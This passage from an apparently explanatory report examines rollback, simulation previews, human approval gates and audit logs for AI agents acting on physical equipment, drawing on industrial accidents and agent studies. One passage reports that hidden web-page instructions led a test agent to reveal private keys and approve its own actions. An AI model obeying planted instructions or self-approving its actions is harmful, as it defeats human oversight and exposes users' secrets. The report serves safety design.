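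The number of devices also affects recovery. Software can send a command to hundreds of controllers almost at once, but if it cannot reverse the command over the network, people have to make repairs site by site. In Ukraine, the attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of one another, and engineers then had to travel to the substations. In Lviv, staff restarted an average of 23 heating points an hour over the first seven and a half hours. An agent that manages many buildings could make the same mistake in all of them before anyone corrected the first.

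### Where writing the old value back is enough

These incidents are extreme, and rollback can still be useful for physical equipment. Operators change setpoints all the time, mostly by small amounts, and often change them back. The right dose at Oldsmar varied with the chemistry of the local groundwater, so the plant allowed a wide range of values. A change to 110 or 111, if that was what somebody meant to enter, would have left little to undo.

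A wrong setting can be easier to undo when the process responds slowly. The test chamber in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant has a time constant of about three hours. If its temperature follows the usual exponential curve, the share of the eventual change that has happened after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/180). Suppose an agent enters a setpoint that would eventually make the chamber 2 °C too warm. The chamber is about 0.1 °C too warm after ten minutes (5 per cent of the change) and nearly 0.6 °C too warm after an hour (28 per cent). If someone restores the old setpoint after ten minutes, the extra warmth fades and the only lasting effect is a little wasted energy, so for most purposes the error is completely undone.

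An error in a slow process can still do harm, though. The chamber recovers because its air mixes and the extra heat leaks away or the cooling removes it. A batch of overdosed water in a pipe may become somewhat diluted, but most of the chemical travels on with it. Even if both processes had the same delay, restoring the setpoint would be enough for the chamber, but the water would still need treatment.

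Anyone who watches only the result of a slow process can also miss a mistake. A rise of 0.1 °C in the chamber is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The operator at Oldsmar caught the error early by seeing the setpoint change. Someone relying on the acidity alarms would have reacted later, though perhaps still in time. In Lviv the controllers reported false measurements, so the readings could have misled even careful staff. A long delay gives people time to undo an action only if they have a reliable early sign of it.

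Backups of controller programs are also worth having because they shorten the time needed to reverse a change. They work best when the device still accepts a program, the copy is up to date, and the process can wait while staff reload the program. Even then, reloading does not restore the plant's physical condition. Temperatures, pressures and levels will have changed while the turbine stood idle, so staff still have to check them before starting it.

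## Preview: what a simulation can and cannot show before the action

Rollback deals with a mistake after the command has gone out. A preview should let someone catch the mistake earlier, by showing what a command will do while they can still cancel it. A preview of a file edit lists the exact changes, but a preview of a valve or heater command is a forecast and can be wrong.

### Why a physical preview is a forecast

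With a file, software can read the exact starting state and check that nobody has changed it before saving.

A tank of liquid is less obliging. If the level now is *h*₀, liquid flows in at a rate *q*ᵢₙ and out at a rate *q*ₒᵤₜ, and the tank has a cross-section *A*, then the level after *t* minutes should be:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ + (*q*ᵢₙ − *q*ₒᵤₜ) × *t* / *A*

Suppose a tank is 2.4 metres tall, its cross-section is 2 square metres and its gauge reads 1 metre. An agent proposes to let in 0.5 cubic metres a minute while a pump removes 0.3 cubic metres a minute, for ten minutes. The forecast level is 1 + 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 2 metres, which is 40 centimetres below the top.

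This forecast has three possible sources of error. The model of the plant may be wrong, for example because the pump has worn and removes only 0.2 cubic metres a minute. The measured starting state may be wrong, for example because the gauge reads half a metre low. Or a disturbance may occur after the forecast, such as a colleague opening another inlet halfway through and adding 0.2 cubic metres a minute. Any one of these would raise the liquid to 2.5 metres and make the tank overflow.

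The faulty gauge puts the forecast off by a constant half metre. The error from the worn pump grows by 5 centimetres every minute, so it matters less in a short forecast. Engineers can't measure a disturbance before it happens, but they can allow a margin for the usual ones.

### Digital twins and hardware-in-the-loop testing

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular plant or machine, kept up to date with live data from the real one. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use stricter terms in *From Detection to Action*. A digital model has no automatic link to the plant, a digital shadow automatically receives data from it, and a digital twin also sends data back.

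Live data mainly helps with the starting state, since the simulation can begin from the latest readings instead of numbers someone typed in last week. Engineers can also use the data to correct the model, for instance if the pump keeps moving less liquid than the simulation predicts. Live data doesn't help the simulation predict later disturbances, and the simulation will use a faulty sensor's readings unless something checks them.

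In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated process. The simulator sends the controller the signals it would normally receive from sensors, and calculates how the process would respond to the controller's commands. Because the controller is real, the test can expose faults in its program or timing. The process is still a model, so the test will not reveal problems the model leaves out, such as a worn pump.

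### Two heaters on a desk

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, designed a system of agents that simulates each action before taking it. A monitoring agent starts the process when a reading leaves its permitted range. An action agent, which is a language model, proposes a change. A simulation agent tries the change on a digital twin, and a validation agent checks the outcome against the plant's limits. If the change fails this check, a reprompting agent explains the problem to the action agent, which tries again. If the attempts run out, the system is designed to hand control to a cautious fallback program or a person.

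In the first test, which involved no equipment, language models had to find a route from a faulty state to a normal one through a diagram of permitted steps, and the simulation agent checked each step against the diagram. The test used 20 random diagrams at each of ten sizes, from 4 to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, in under five seconds on average. A small Llama model did so for only 30 per cent of the largest diagrams. Retries often failed because a model proposed a route that the simulation agent had already rejected.

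Here the preview was as exact as a diff because it had nothing outside the diagram to predict. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability.

The second test used real hardware, but only two heaters on desktop teaching kits, with a fan blowing on one of them. The agents had to hold the average temperature at a target by choosing each heater's power, up to 0.3 watts, for the next 30 seconds. The published prompts had the language model itself calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead, which it did badly. In one example, it predicted a rise of 3.7 °C between the third and the thirtieth second, while a numerical solution of the heat equation gave 0.5 °C. The models sometimes left out the heat lost to the air, or treated the whole 30 seconds as a single step.

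The system was also slow. With GPT-3.5 and the real heaters, it took an average of 34 seconds, and at most 73, to settle on the power for the next 30 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the new readings conflicted with the model's predictions, which led to more retries and more delay.

Vyas and Mercangöz then replaced the heaters with a simulated twin that paused while the model generated its response. The average response time fell to 12 seconds. Pausing makes experiments easier to repeat, but an operator cannot pause a real plant in the same way.

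They also compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which sets its correction from the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was about a third larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large on the twin. The PID controller's own error was 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as on the twin, though part of that gap probably came from varying room conditions and starting temperatures. Testing only on the twin would have made both controllers seem more accurate than they were on the real heaters.

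The tests did not use the fallback described in the design. When the retries ran out, the system kept the last route it had found or applied the best available heater setting, so a setting that had failed the check could still reach the heaters.

### Faults in a mixing plant and a reactor

The 2026 system comes from a larger team that includes both Vyas and Mercangöz, and it uses language models for fewer jobs. Ordinary software detects the fault. One language model, the planning agent, then reads a structured description of the plant and chooses a target operating state, and another, the action agent, chooses the commands or setpoints to reach it. A conventional simulation runs those commands or setpoints with the fault included, and fixed rules check the result. The rules cover operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which block an action while a dangerous condition holds. If the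 simulation or the rules show a problem, the models get feedback and try again. If they find no valid action in time, the system is designed to hand control to a separate safety system.

Vyas and colleagues tested the system only on simulations of a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and a laboratory mixing unit in Hamburg, which has four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, which newer models have long since surpassed.

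| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successful runs out of 10 | GPT-4o-mini: successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

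On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini scored 60 out of 60 overall and GPT-4o-mini scored 51. These totals apparently include ten runs without a fault. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini scored 28 out of 30 and GPT-4o-mini scored 23.

A successful recovery could reduce output. When the reactor's cooling surface fouled, the temperature kept rising even with cooling at its maximum. The model solved this by feeding in less material so that the reaction gave off less heat. The reactor then ran stably but made less product.

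GPT-4o-mini failed in two ways on the mixing unit. With the weakened pump, it turned on everything the plan required but often added the main pump, which the plan excluded. With the faulty sensor, it sometimes chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. Retries fixed only 44 per cent of the runs that needed correction with the weakened pump and 33 per cent with the faulty sensor.

Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model. Each call to a language model took two or three seconds, and retrieving data, simulating, checking and retrying took up the rest of the time. Vyas and colleagues consider this fast enough for processes that need intervention every few seconds or minutes, but not for safety systems that must respond in milliseconds.

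### What an imperfect simulation still catches

Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful, because many bad commands would have effects far from the intended ones. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-5 to slow a motor down, a very crude model of the motor would have shown that GPT-5's command would speed it up. At Oldsmar, the wrong setpoint was 111 times the right one, so a forecast that was off by half would still have shown a dangerous dose.

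In the reactor tests, the simulation was better at stopping bad actions than at helping a weak model find good ones. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries per run, so over ten runs the check stopped roughly 20 proposals that would not have brought the reactor back under control. All ten runs then succeeded. GPT-4o-mini failed in six runs with the same fault, mostly because it ran out of retries. When that happened, a fixed fallback policy took over, and Vyas and colleagues counted the run as a failure even though the reactor may have kept working.

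These tests could not measure how often the simulation would approve an action that then goes wrong on a real plant, because the plant was itself a simulation and the system relies on its twin representing the plant well. The planning agent was also told which fault had occurred. In a real plant, the diagnosis might be wrong, and the twin can only simulate faults that someone has modelled in advance.

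Vyas and colleagues suggest checking actions against a range of possible conditions instead of a single forecast. In the tank example, an engineer who knows that the gauge can be off by half a metre would check the proposal against a final level of 2.5 metres as well as 2, and reject it. The check would also reject the proposal when the gauge is right. The method also depends on knowing how wrong the gauge can be, and at a Texas refinery in 2005 the error was far larger than anyone there suspected.

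### Texas City: a forecast would have started from a false level

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a 52-metre tower for separating liquid hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid into the tower for about three hours while the outlet valve was closed. The tower overflowed, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the liquid level shown on the control screen with the level that investigators later calculated.

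| Time | Reading, as a share of the gauge's range | Height the reading implied | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The gauge covered only the bottom few metres of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged object, and it was calibrated for a denser liquid. Once the object was fully covered, adding more liquid did not change the reading. But heating made the liquid less dense, so it pushed up less strongly and the reading fell while the tower filled.

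The operator had reason to believe the gauge, since he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm should have revealed the error but did not sound. Workers could not check the level by eye either, because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

The CSB does not describe anyone running a forecast that day, but one could easily have gone wrong. A digital twin that took its starting level from the gauge at 13:04 would have begun with almost 50 metres of empty tower, when there were actually about 4 metres left.

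A twin that also tracked the flows could have exposed the problem. At 10:10, about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and a meter showed about 4,100 leaving. The meter was wrong too, because almost nothing was leaving. Even with the faulty figure, and assuming steady flows, the twin would have calculated that about 1,900 barrels (300 cubic metres) had built up by 12:59, when liquid finally began to flow out. The level gauge showed a decline over the same period. Comparing the two would have shown that something was wrong, though not which instrument was faulty.

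The CSB criticised the control system for showing the inflow and outflow on separate screens and for not calculating the balance between them. A control system at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, had the same gap before an explosion there in 1994. After the explosion, the UK safety regulator recommended that such systems show material balances where appropriate.

Knowing the true level would not have been enough for an accurate forecast. The operator began opening the outlet valve at 12:42, and by 13:04 more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it. The tank formula above would predict a falling level, but the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated up. Ten minutes later it spilled over the top. Draining the tower added to the heating, because the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming liquid. To forecast the effect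 of opening the valve, a simulation would have had to include the heat exchanger and the boiling as well as the flows.

### Bellingham: a change tried out on the live computer

At Texas City, a good preview would have needed a detailed model and trustworthy readings. A much simpler test might have helped at Bellingham, Washington, where a petrol pipeline burst on 10 June 1999. Shortly before 15:00, a system administrator at the Olympic Pipe Line Company began adding two records to a database on the SCADA computer that was running the pipeline. The records would store pump vibration data and did not command any equipment.

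*Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the accident. Database errors appeared at about 15:10. Just before 15:19, as pressure built up in the pipeline, the computer failed to carry out an operator's command to start another pump, then stopped responding to commands. A valve farther along the line later closed automatically, and between 15:27 and 15:28 the pressure behind it rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch. The pipe burst and released about 900,000 litres of petrol into a creek. The petrol caught fire an hour and a half later. The accident killed two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man.

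The database work was one of five probable causes. The others included damage to the pipe from construction work in 1994 and the company's failure to test its safety devices properly. Still, the NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have prevented the pressure rise if the computer had kept responding.

A difference listing would probably not have helped, because the administrator repeatedly checked the format of the new records and found nothing wrong, noticing a typing error only later, while deleting them. The fault appeared when the computer used the records, so the way to find it was to run them on another computer. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* concluded that thorough off-line testing might have revealed the errors in time, and asked the pipeline regulator to advise operators to set up a separate workstation for such work. Such testing could still have missed the errors, since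 a test computer that is not running a pipeline may not fail in the same way.

Olympic had a second, identical computer, but it was no use for testing because it was the backup, and the system automatically copied every database change to it.

This kind of test doesn't need to predict how the pipeline will behave, because one computer can stand in for another. Zhong and colleagues' staging area for files relies on much the same advantage, but a refinery cannot keep a spare tower for testing valve commands.

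A test had also given false reassurance before the accident. A relief valve was supposed to divert fuel if pressure got too high, but the supplier had configured it for low pressures. A mechanic adjusted it and tested its pilot, the small valve that triggers the main one, several times, and the pilot opened at the right pressure every time. But the mechanic had isolated the pilot from the main valve and applied pressure with a hand-held pump or similar hydraulic equipment, so the tests did not show how the whole valve would behave in service. The NTSB called for test procedures that come closer to actual operation.

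### Testing in stages

CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing AI systems in stages before using them in a working plant. Operators should start on equipment set aside for testing, where they can repeat simple simulations quickly. As the system matures, they can move to more realistic setups, including hardware in the loop. The system should go into production only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there.

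The agencies add that software copies of controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects do not need modelling. This applies to the Bellingham database change but not to opening the outlet valve at Texas City.

Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one misses. A simple simulation would catch a missing minus sign. But if it paused while the model worked, as Vyas and Mercangöz's twin did, it would miss the delays they found with the real heaters. A hardware-in-the-loop test normally runs in real time, so the simulated process would keep changing while the agent decided what to do. CISA lists such delays among the safety effects that operators should test for.

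After staged testing, an operator still needs to preview each action. Testing can show that an agent usually copes with the situations its testers thought of, but not whether a particular command suits the current conditions. The same simulation can be used for both testing and previews, as can the software that some automated laboratories use to check a protocol before a robot runs it.

In either role, the simulation has to be updated when the plant changes. CISA warns that AI models can become less accurate when a production process changes, and recommends that operators keep validating them. A digital twin can go out of date for the same reason. At Texas City, nobody had updated the data sheet for calibrating the level gauge in 30 years. It dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid.

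## Approval: what a person can judge in the time available

An accurate preview helps prevent harm only if someone can still stop the action. An approval gate gives a person that chance only if the action waits for their answer, they can see what matters about the action, they have enough time to judge it, and a refusal stops it.

Recent tests suggest that many agents do not reliably meet the waiting and refusal conditions, even though these depend mostly on software and might seem the easiest to meet.

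### Actions that went ahead during the pause

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval gate to test. In each of the other five, an action could happen while the agent was waiting for approval.

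When an agent does several things at once, a request for approval can come too late. Suppose one step has two parallel branches, one asking for approval and the other sending a payment. The framework pauses the first branch but lets the second continue, so the payment goes out before the person can answer. Khan confirmed this with a real web request, which arrived about half a second before a scripted refusal.

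Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, went ahead during the pause. None of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval went ahead during the pause. Developers can therefore avoid the problem by placing every consequential action after the request, but they have to remember to do it.

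In another test, four language models each attempted three tasks, 100 times per task. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened every time a model requested the relevant actions together, and the models differed only in how often they did so.

Khan chose those three tasks because they were likely to trigger the problem, so the 18 per cent rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models tended to look things up in parallel but make changes one at a time. But when a task had two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in them described an action going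 ahead during a pause.

Work on physical equipment often has steps that depend on each other. An agent might, in the same step, ask to open a valve and start the pump that draws liquid through it. If the approval gate holds the valve command but not the pump command, the pump runs dry until someone responds to the request. Khan tested only software tools, but the framework handles a pump command like any other tool call.

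In the tests, when a person approved a request, both versions of LangGraph reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action that came before the request in that step happened twice. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the user had cancelled the run.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must call before acting. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides. It blocks an action if the person has rejected it, if it has already gone ahead once, or if the user has cancelled the run. With SoundGate, no action went ahead during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the check added about a millisecond to each change. But a tool that the developer forgot to connect to SoundGate would act without approval, unless the operating system blocked its other connections. In a plant, the agent must therefore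 have no route to the controller that bypasses SoundGate.

### Select-before-operate

Power companies have long built a similar check, called select-before-operate, into their equipment. A control centre must send two messages to open a circuit breaker. The first selects the breaker and states the intended action. The device at the substation checks that it can carry out the command and repeats the selection back, without moving anything. If the reply is correct, the control centre sends a second message telling the device to operate. The device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives within a time limit, often well under a minute; otherwise the selection lapses.

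This procedure catches a message that interference has corrupted or that has reached the wrong device, because the selection, the reply and the second message will not all match. Control screens often highlight the selected breaker before the operator confirms, which helps catch an accidental click on the wrong one. In some systems, selecting a breaker also reserves it, so that two people cannot operate it at once.

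Select-before-operate does not catch a wrong decision. An operator who wrongly believes that breaker 12 feeds an empty building will select breaker 12, see it highlighted and open it. An agent that had chosen the wrong breaker would send matching select and operate messages, as would an attacker in control of an operator's screen. The procedure does not require a person, since software can send both messages.

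### Deciding when to ask

A gate also needs a rule for which actions require consent. Magentic-UI, as described earlier, classifies actions as always, maybe or never irreversible, and has a second language model decide the "maybe" cases.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 scenarios in which a user's request or a website could draw the agent into something risky. None did so under the default settings, but it is hard to tell how much the approval prompts contributed, because the agent also worked in an isolated environment with a fresh browser that held no passwords. With the protections off, hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to reveal private keys. They even led it to log into its own control page and approve its own actions, so approval prompts are useless if the agent can reach that page.

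The team also observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for about an hour each. Six thought an approval prompt was unnecessary before the system added an item to a shopping cart, but participants generally wanted prompts for higher-risk actions, such as payments. Two preferred more prompts than were critically necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

Many commands to physical equipment would probably be "maybe" cases. To judge a command to drain a tank, for example, the second language model would need to know where the pipe leads.

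A person asked to approve "open valve 7" can judge very little unless they already know what the valve does. Adding sensor readings to the prompt helps only if the readings are right. At Texas City, a prompt with the tower's level reading would have falsely reassured the operator while the tower was filling up.

### Approval fatigue

People may not read a prompt carefully even when it contains all the right information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

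Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off approval prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

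One reason to be cautious about these figures is that Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts, by default, with an automated check. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with a command that threatened their own files. But this difference would not easily explain why they became worse at noticing dangerous commands as the session went on.

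The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. But this check was designed for software, where it can detect, for example, whether a command would discard unsaved work. A similar check for a valve command would need data on the state of the plant. Even for software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

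Better rules about when to ask may not be enough to prevent fatigue. In the replayed agent runs described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi's five classes produced as many prompts as asking before every change.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

Control room operators had a similar problem with alarms long before AI agents existed. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after operators had struggled for several hours with a plant disrupted by a lightning storm. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

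HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The accident led the HSE to take a more critical approach to alarms and publish guidance on them, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) reports that the international standard IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191 both aim for about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. EEMUA 191 has since reached its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional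 body, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven were receiving alarms at 25 times that rate.

Many plants have far exceeded these limits. HPOG, a group concerned with human performance in the oil and gas industry, sets EEMUA's recommendations beside actual figures:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
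|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

ABB partly blames how easy it has become to add alarms. Until the 1970s, each alarm required panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add one with a click. Approval prompts are just as easy for an agent's developer to add, and the burden falls on whoever has to answer them.

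Plants can reduce the number of alarms by reviewing each one and removing those that need no response. ABB, which sells this service, reports that a gas plant in Egypt went from 400 alarms per ten minutes to 8, and from 25 shutdowns a year to 6. ABB also advises against using alarms for normal events, such as a pump stopping. Asking a person to approve every routine setpoint change would be a similar mistake.

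The limits apply to alarms, but an operator who also supervises an agent has to divide the same attention between alarms and approval requests. Both are likely to peak when something goes wrong at the plant, because alarms sound and an agent trying to fix the problem has more changes to propose. The operator also has the least time to consider those changes then.

A request can also take longer to judge than an alarm. A well-designed alarm has a defined response that the operator can learn in advance, but an agent may propose something the operator has never considered.

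### How long a person needs

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that alarms should leave operators enough time to respond before conditions get worse. Process safety time is the interval between a fault and the accident it would cause if nothing intervened. Akintoye and Harrow warn in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that designers often pay too little attention to this interval and to how long the operator will need to respond.

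The safety consultancy exida gives a rule of thumb in exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009). A safety calculation can assume that an operator will respond successfully 90 per cent of the time if four conditions hold:

- There are ample signs that the plant needs to shut down.
- The operator has had training in the right response.
- The operator has more than 20 minutes to carry it out.
- Someone is always monitoring the process, including during breaks.

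A check that works 90 per cent of the time would prevent nine accidents in ten. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if a plant relies on an alarm and an operator for more than this tenfold reduction in risk, the whole arrangement has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. A check that caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent fewer than one accident in seven. A trained operator should do better than the testers, but probably not if the agent sends a long series of routine requests.

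Twenty minutes is a long time in many processes. The tank in the preview example is 2.4 metres tall, and the liquid in it rises by 10 centimetres a minute. To give an operator 20 minutes before it overflows, the alarm would have to sound when the liquid was only 40 centimetres deep. If the tank filled at a tenth of that speed, the alarm could sound at 2.2 metres.

Other processes are much faster. At Bellingham, the pressure behind the closed valve rose almost sevenfold in about a minute. Opening a circuit breaker cuts the power at once. Automatic equipment can respond this quickly more easily than a person can. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, gives typical closing times for shutdown valves of half a second to two seconds per inch of valve size. A ten-inch valve would close in 5 to 20 seconds, while an operator might still be reading the prompt.

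A delay in approval can also make a safe proposal dangerous. Suppose the agent asks to fill the same tank from 1 metre to 2 metres, and a colleague adds half a metre of liquid while the request is waiting. If the operator then approves the original ten-minute fill, the tank will overflow. To prevent this, the software would have to check the level again after the approval, or let the request expire, as a selection does in select-before-operate.

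An approval system also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. If a request to edit a file goes unanswered, the file stays as it was, but a reactor that needs more cooling keeps heating up while the agent waits for approval.

### What an operator can add

Official guidance for industry favours keeping people involved, with good reason. Operators often know things that no sensor reports. An operator may know that a contractor is inside a vessel that the control system shows as empty and idle, or that a pump sounded wrong that morning. An agent with access only to the plant's data would have no warning against filling the vessel or starting the pump.

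Mozannar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this sort of knowledge helps. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 research questions, both alone and with a second language model playing the user. The system answered 30.3 per cent correctly alone and 42.6 per cent with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model. It answered 51.9 per cent correctly when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had notes on how to solve each question, so the extra information helped more than the extra ability. However, the simulated user did more than approve actions. It also commented on plans and, in the version with notes, supplied the final answer to 18 per cent of the questions.

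Local knowledge can also mislead people. Staff at the Polish heat and power plant knew that contractors were at work and at first blamed them for the stoppage.

Slow processes give people time to use what they know. In the earlier example of a 2 °C setpoint error in Joo and Kim's test chamber, the air warms by only about 0.2 °C in the first 20 minutes, so leaving the error in place while an operator considers the correction would do very little harm. The operator could phone a colleague or go and look at the equipment.

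People may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Some of that gap could be because plans need changing more often. Still, participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study often edited the agent's plan before it started, usually to add preferences that the agent could not have known. A plant operator could likewise edit a plan so that the agent waits until a delivery tanker has left before it starts a pump.

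Approving a plan instead of each step reduces the number of prompts, but the operator gives consent earlier. At 9 a.m., an operator might approve a plan to fill an empty vessel at 2 p.m. If a contractor has climbed inside by then, the approval is still on record, and the plant's data may not show that it is out of date.

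## Audit: what logs record and what they miss

After an agent acts, with or without approval, people need an audit trail to find out what happened. For a physical action, a complete trail records the command the agent sent, the device's response, and the physical result.

### Command, response and result

When an agent edits a file, the command, the computer's report and the result nearly coincide. The command contains the new text, the computer reports that it has saved the text, and anyone can read the saved text back and compare it with the command. A database log of old and new values, of the kind Gray described, is enough to reconstruct earlier states of the data. Software logs can still be incomplete, as with the build command whose log omitted the files it touched. But those missing effects were also data, so a more thorough log on the same computer could have included them.

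With equipment, the command, the reported state and the physical result can differ, as in the earlier chlorine example. If an agent opens a drain valve, the controller may accept the command and a position switch may report that the valve is open, even though a blocked pipe keeps liquid from leaving the tank. The log can include the flow only if somebody has fitted a flow meter.

Many logs record the command and the response but not the physical result. Joo and Kim's software, for example, recorded both, but evidence of the result had to come from the temperature and humidity sensors.

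Even a log with all three parts can be wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. At Texas City, a meter showed liquid leaving the tower when almost none was. In both cases, a log that accurately copied the control system's data would have repeated the error, and an investigator would have needed another measurement to find it.

### What plants record

Plants usually keep several kinds of record, most of which engineers designed for running the plant and not for auditing it.

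| Record | Typical contents | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | Sensor readings and equipment states over time | The physical result, if there is a suitable sensor |
| Alarm log | When each alarm started and ended, and when an operator acknowledged it | Which warnings reached the operators, and when |
| Operator action log | Setpoint changes and other commands from the control screens | The command |
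| Controller change records | New programs and settings loaded into controllers | Whether the controller's own behaviour had changed |

NIST suggests that an audit log include alarms, operator actions, and changes of configuration or status. If a device has no security log, NIST suggests looking for evidence in the historian, firewall logs, and physical security systems. An investigator might find a setpoint change in one record, the resulting flow in a second, and the names of the people in the control room in a third.

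### Gaps in the records

The most basic problem is older equipment. NIST says that it generally lacks audit tools, and that someone may have to review a device by hand periodically if it cannot supply records automatically. Devices that keep logs may have little room for them, so NIST recommends moving the logs to other storage, even for systems where a failure would have a low impact. At the Polish heat and power plant, copies stored elsewhere would have survived the factory reset that erased the controllers' logs.

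A historian can also miss short events. To save space, it may store a reading only once a minute, or only when the value has changed by more than a set amount. If a valve opens for *d* seconds and the historian stores a reading every *T* seconds, with *d* smaller than *T*, the chance that it records the valve as open is *d*/*T*. For a 20-second opening and one reading a minute, that is one in three. At Bellingham, a historian that stored a reading every five minutes could have recorded one pressure from before the sudden rise and the next from after the pipe burst.

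Logs can also show events in the wrong order when system clocks disagree. Suppose an agent sends a command at 10:00:05 and the valve moves five seconds later, but the controller's clock is 40 seconds slow. The controller will record the movement at 09:59:30, 35 seconds before the command. An investigator could easily conclude that the agent was reacting to a fault it had in fact caused. NIST suggests using a separate system as the authoritative source of time, but it recommends a system-wide audit trail with matched times only for high-impact systems.

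It can also be hard to establish who sent a command. Control room staff often share one login, partly because logging out and in could briefly leave nobody in control of the plant. The log then identifies the account but not the person. NIST warns that OT devices may not enforce non-repudiation (evidence strong enough that someone cannot credibly deny an action). It suggests cameras or a separate device for collecting logs as partial substitutes. Weak evidence can leave basic questions open for years, such as whether an intruder or an employee changed the dose at Oldsmar.

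### The sewage spill at Maroochy Shire

In one Australian case, a log made a large difference but came late. In 2000, the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, Queensland, had 142 pumping stations that communicated with a central control system by radio. Early that year, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and some stations lost contact with it.

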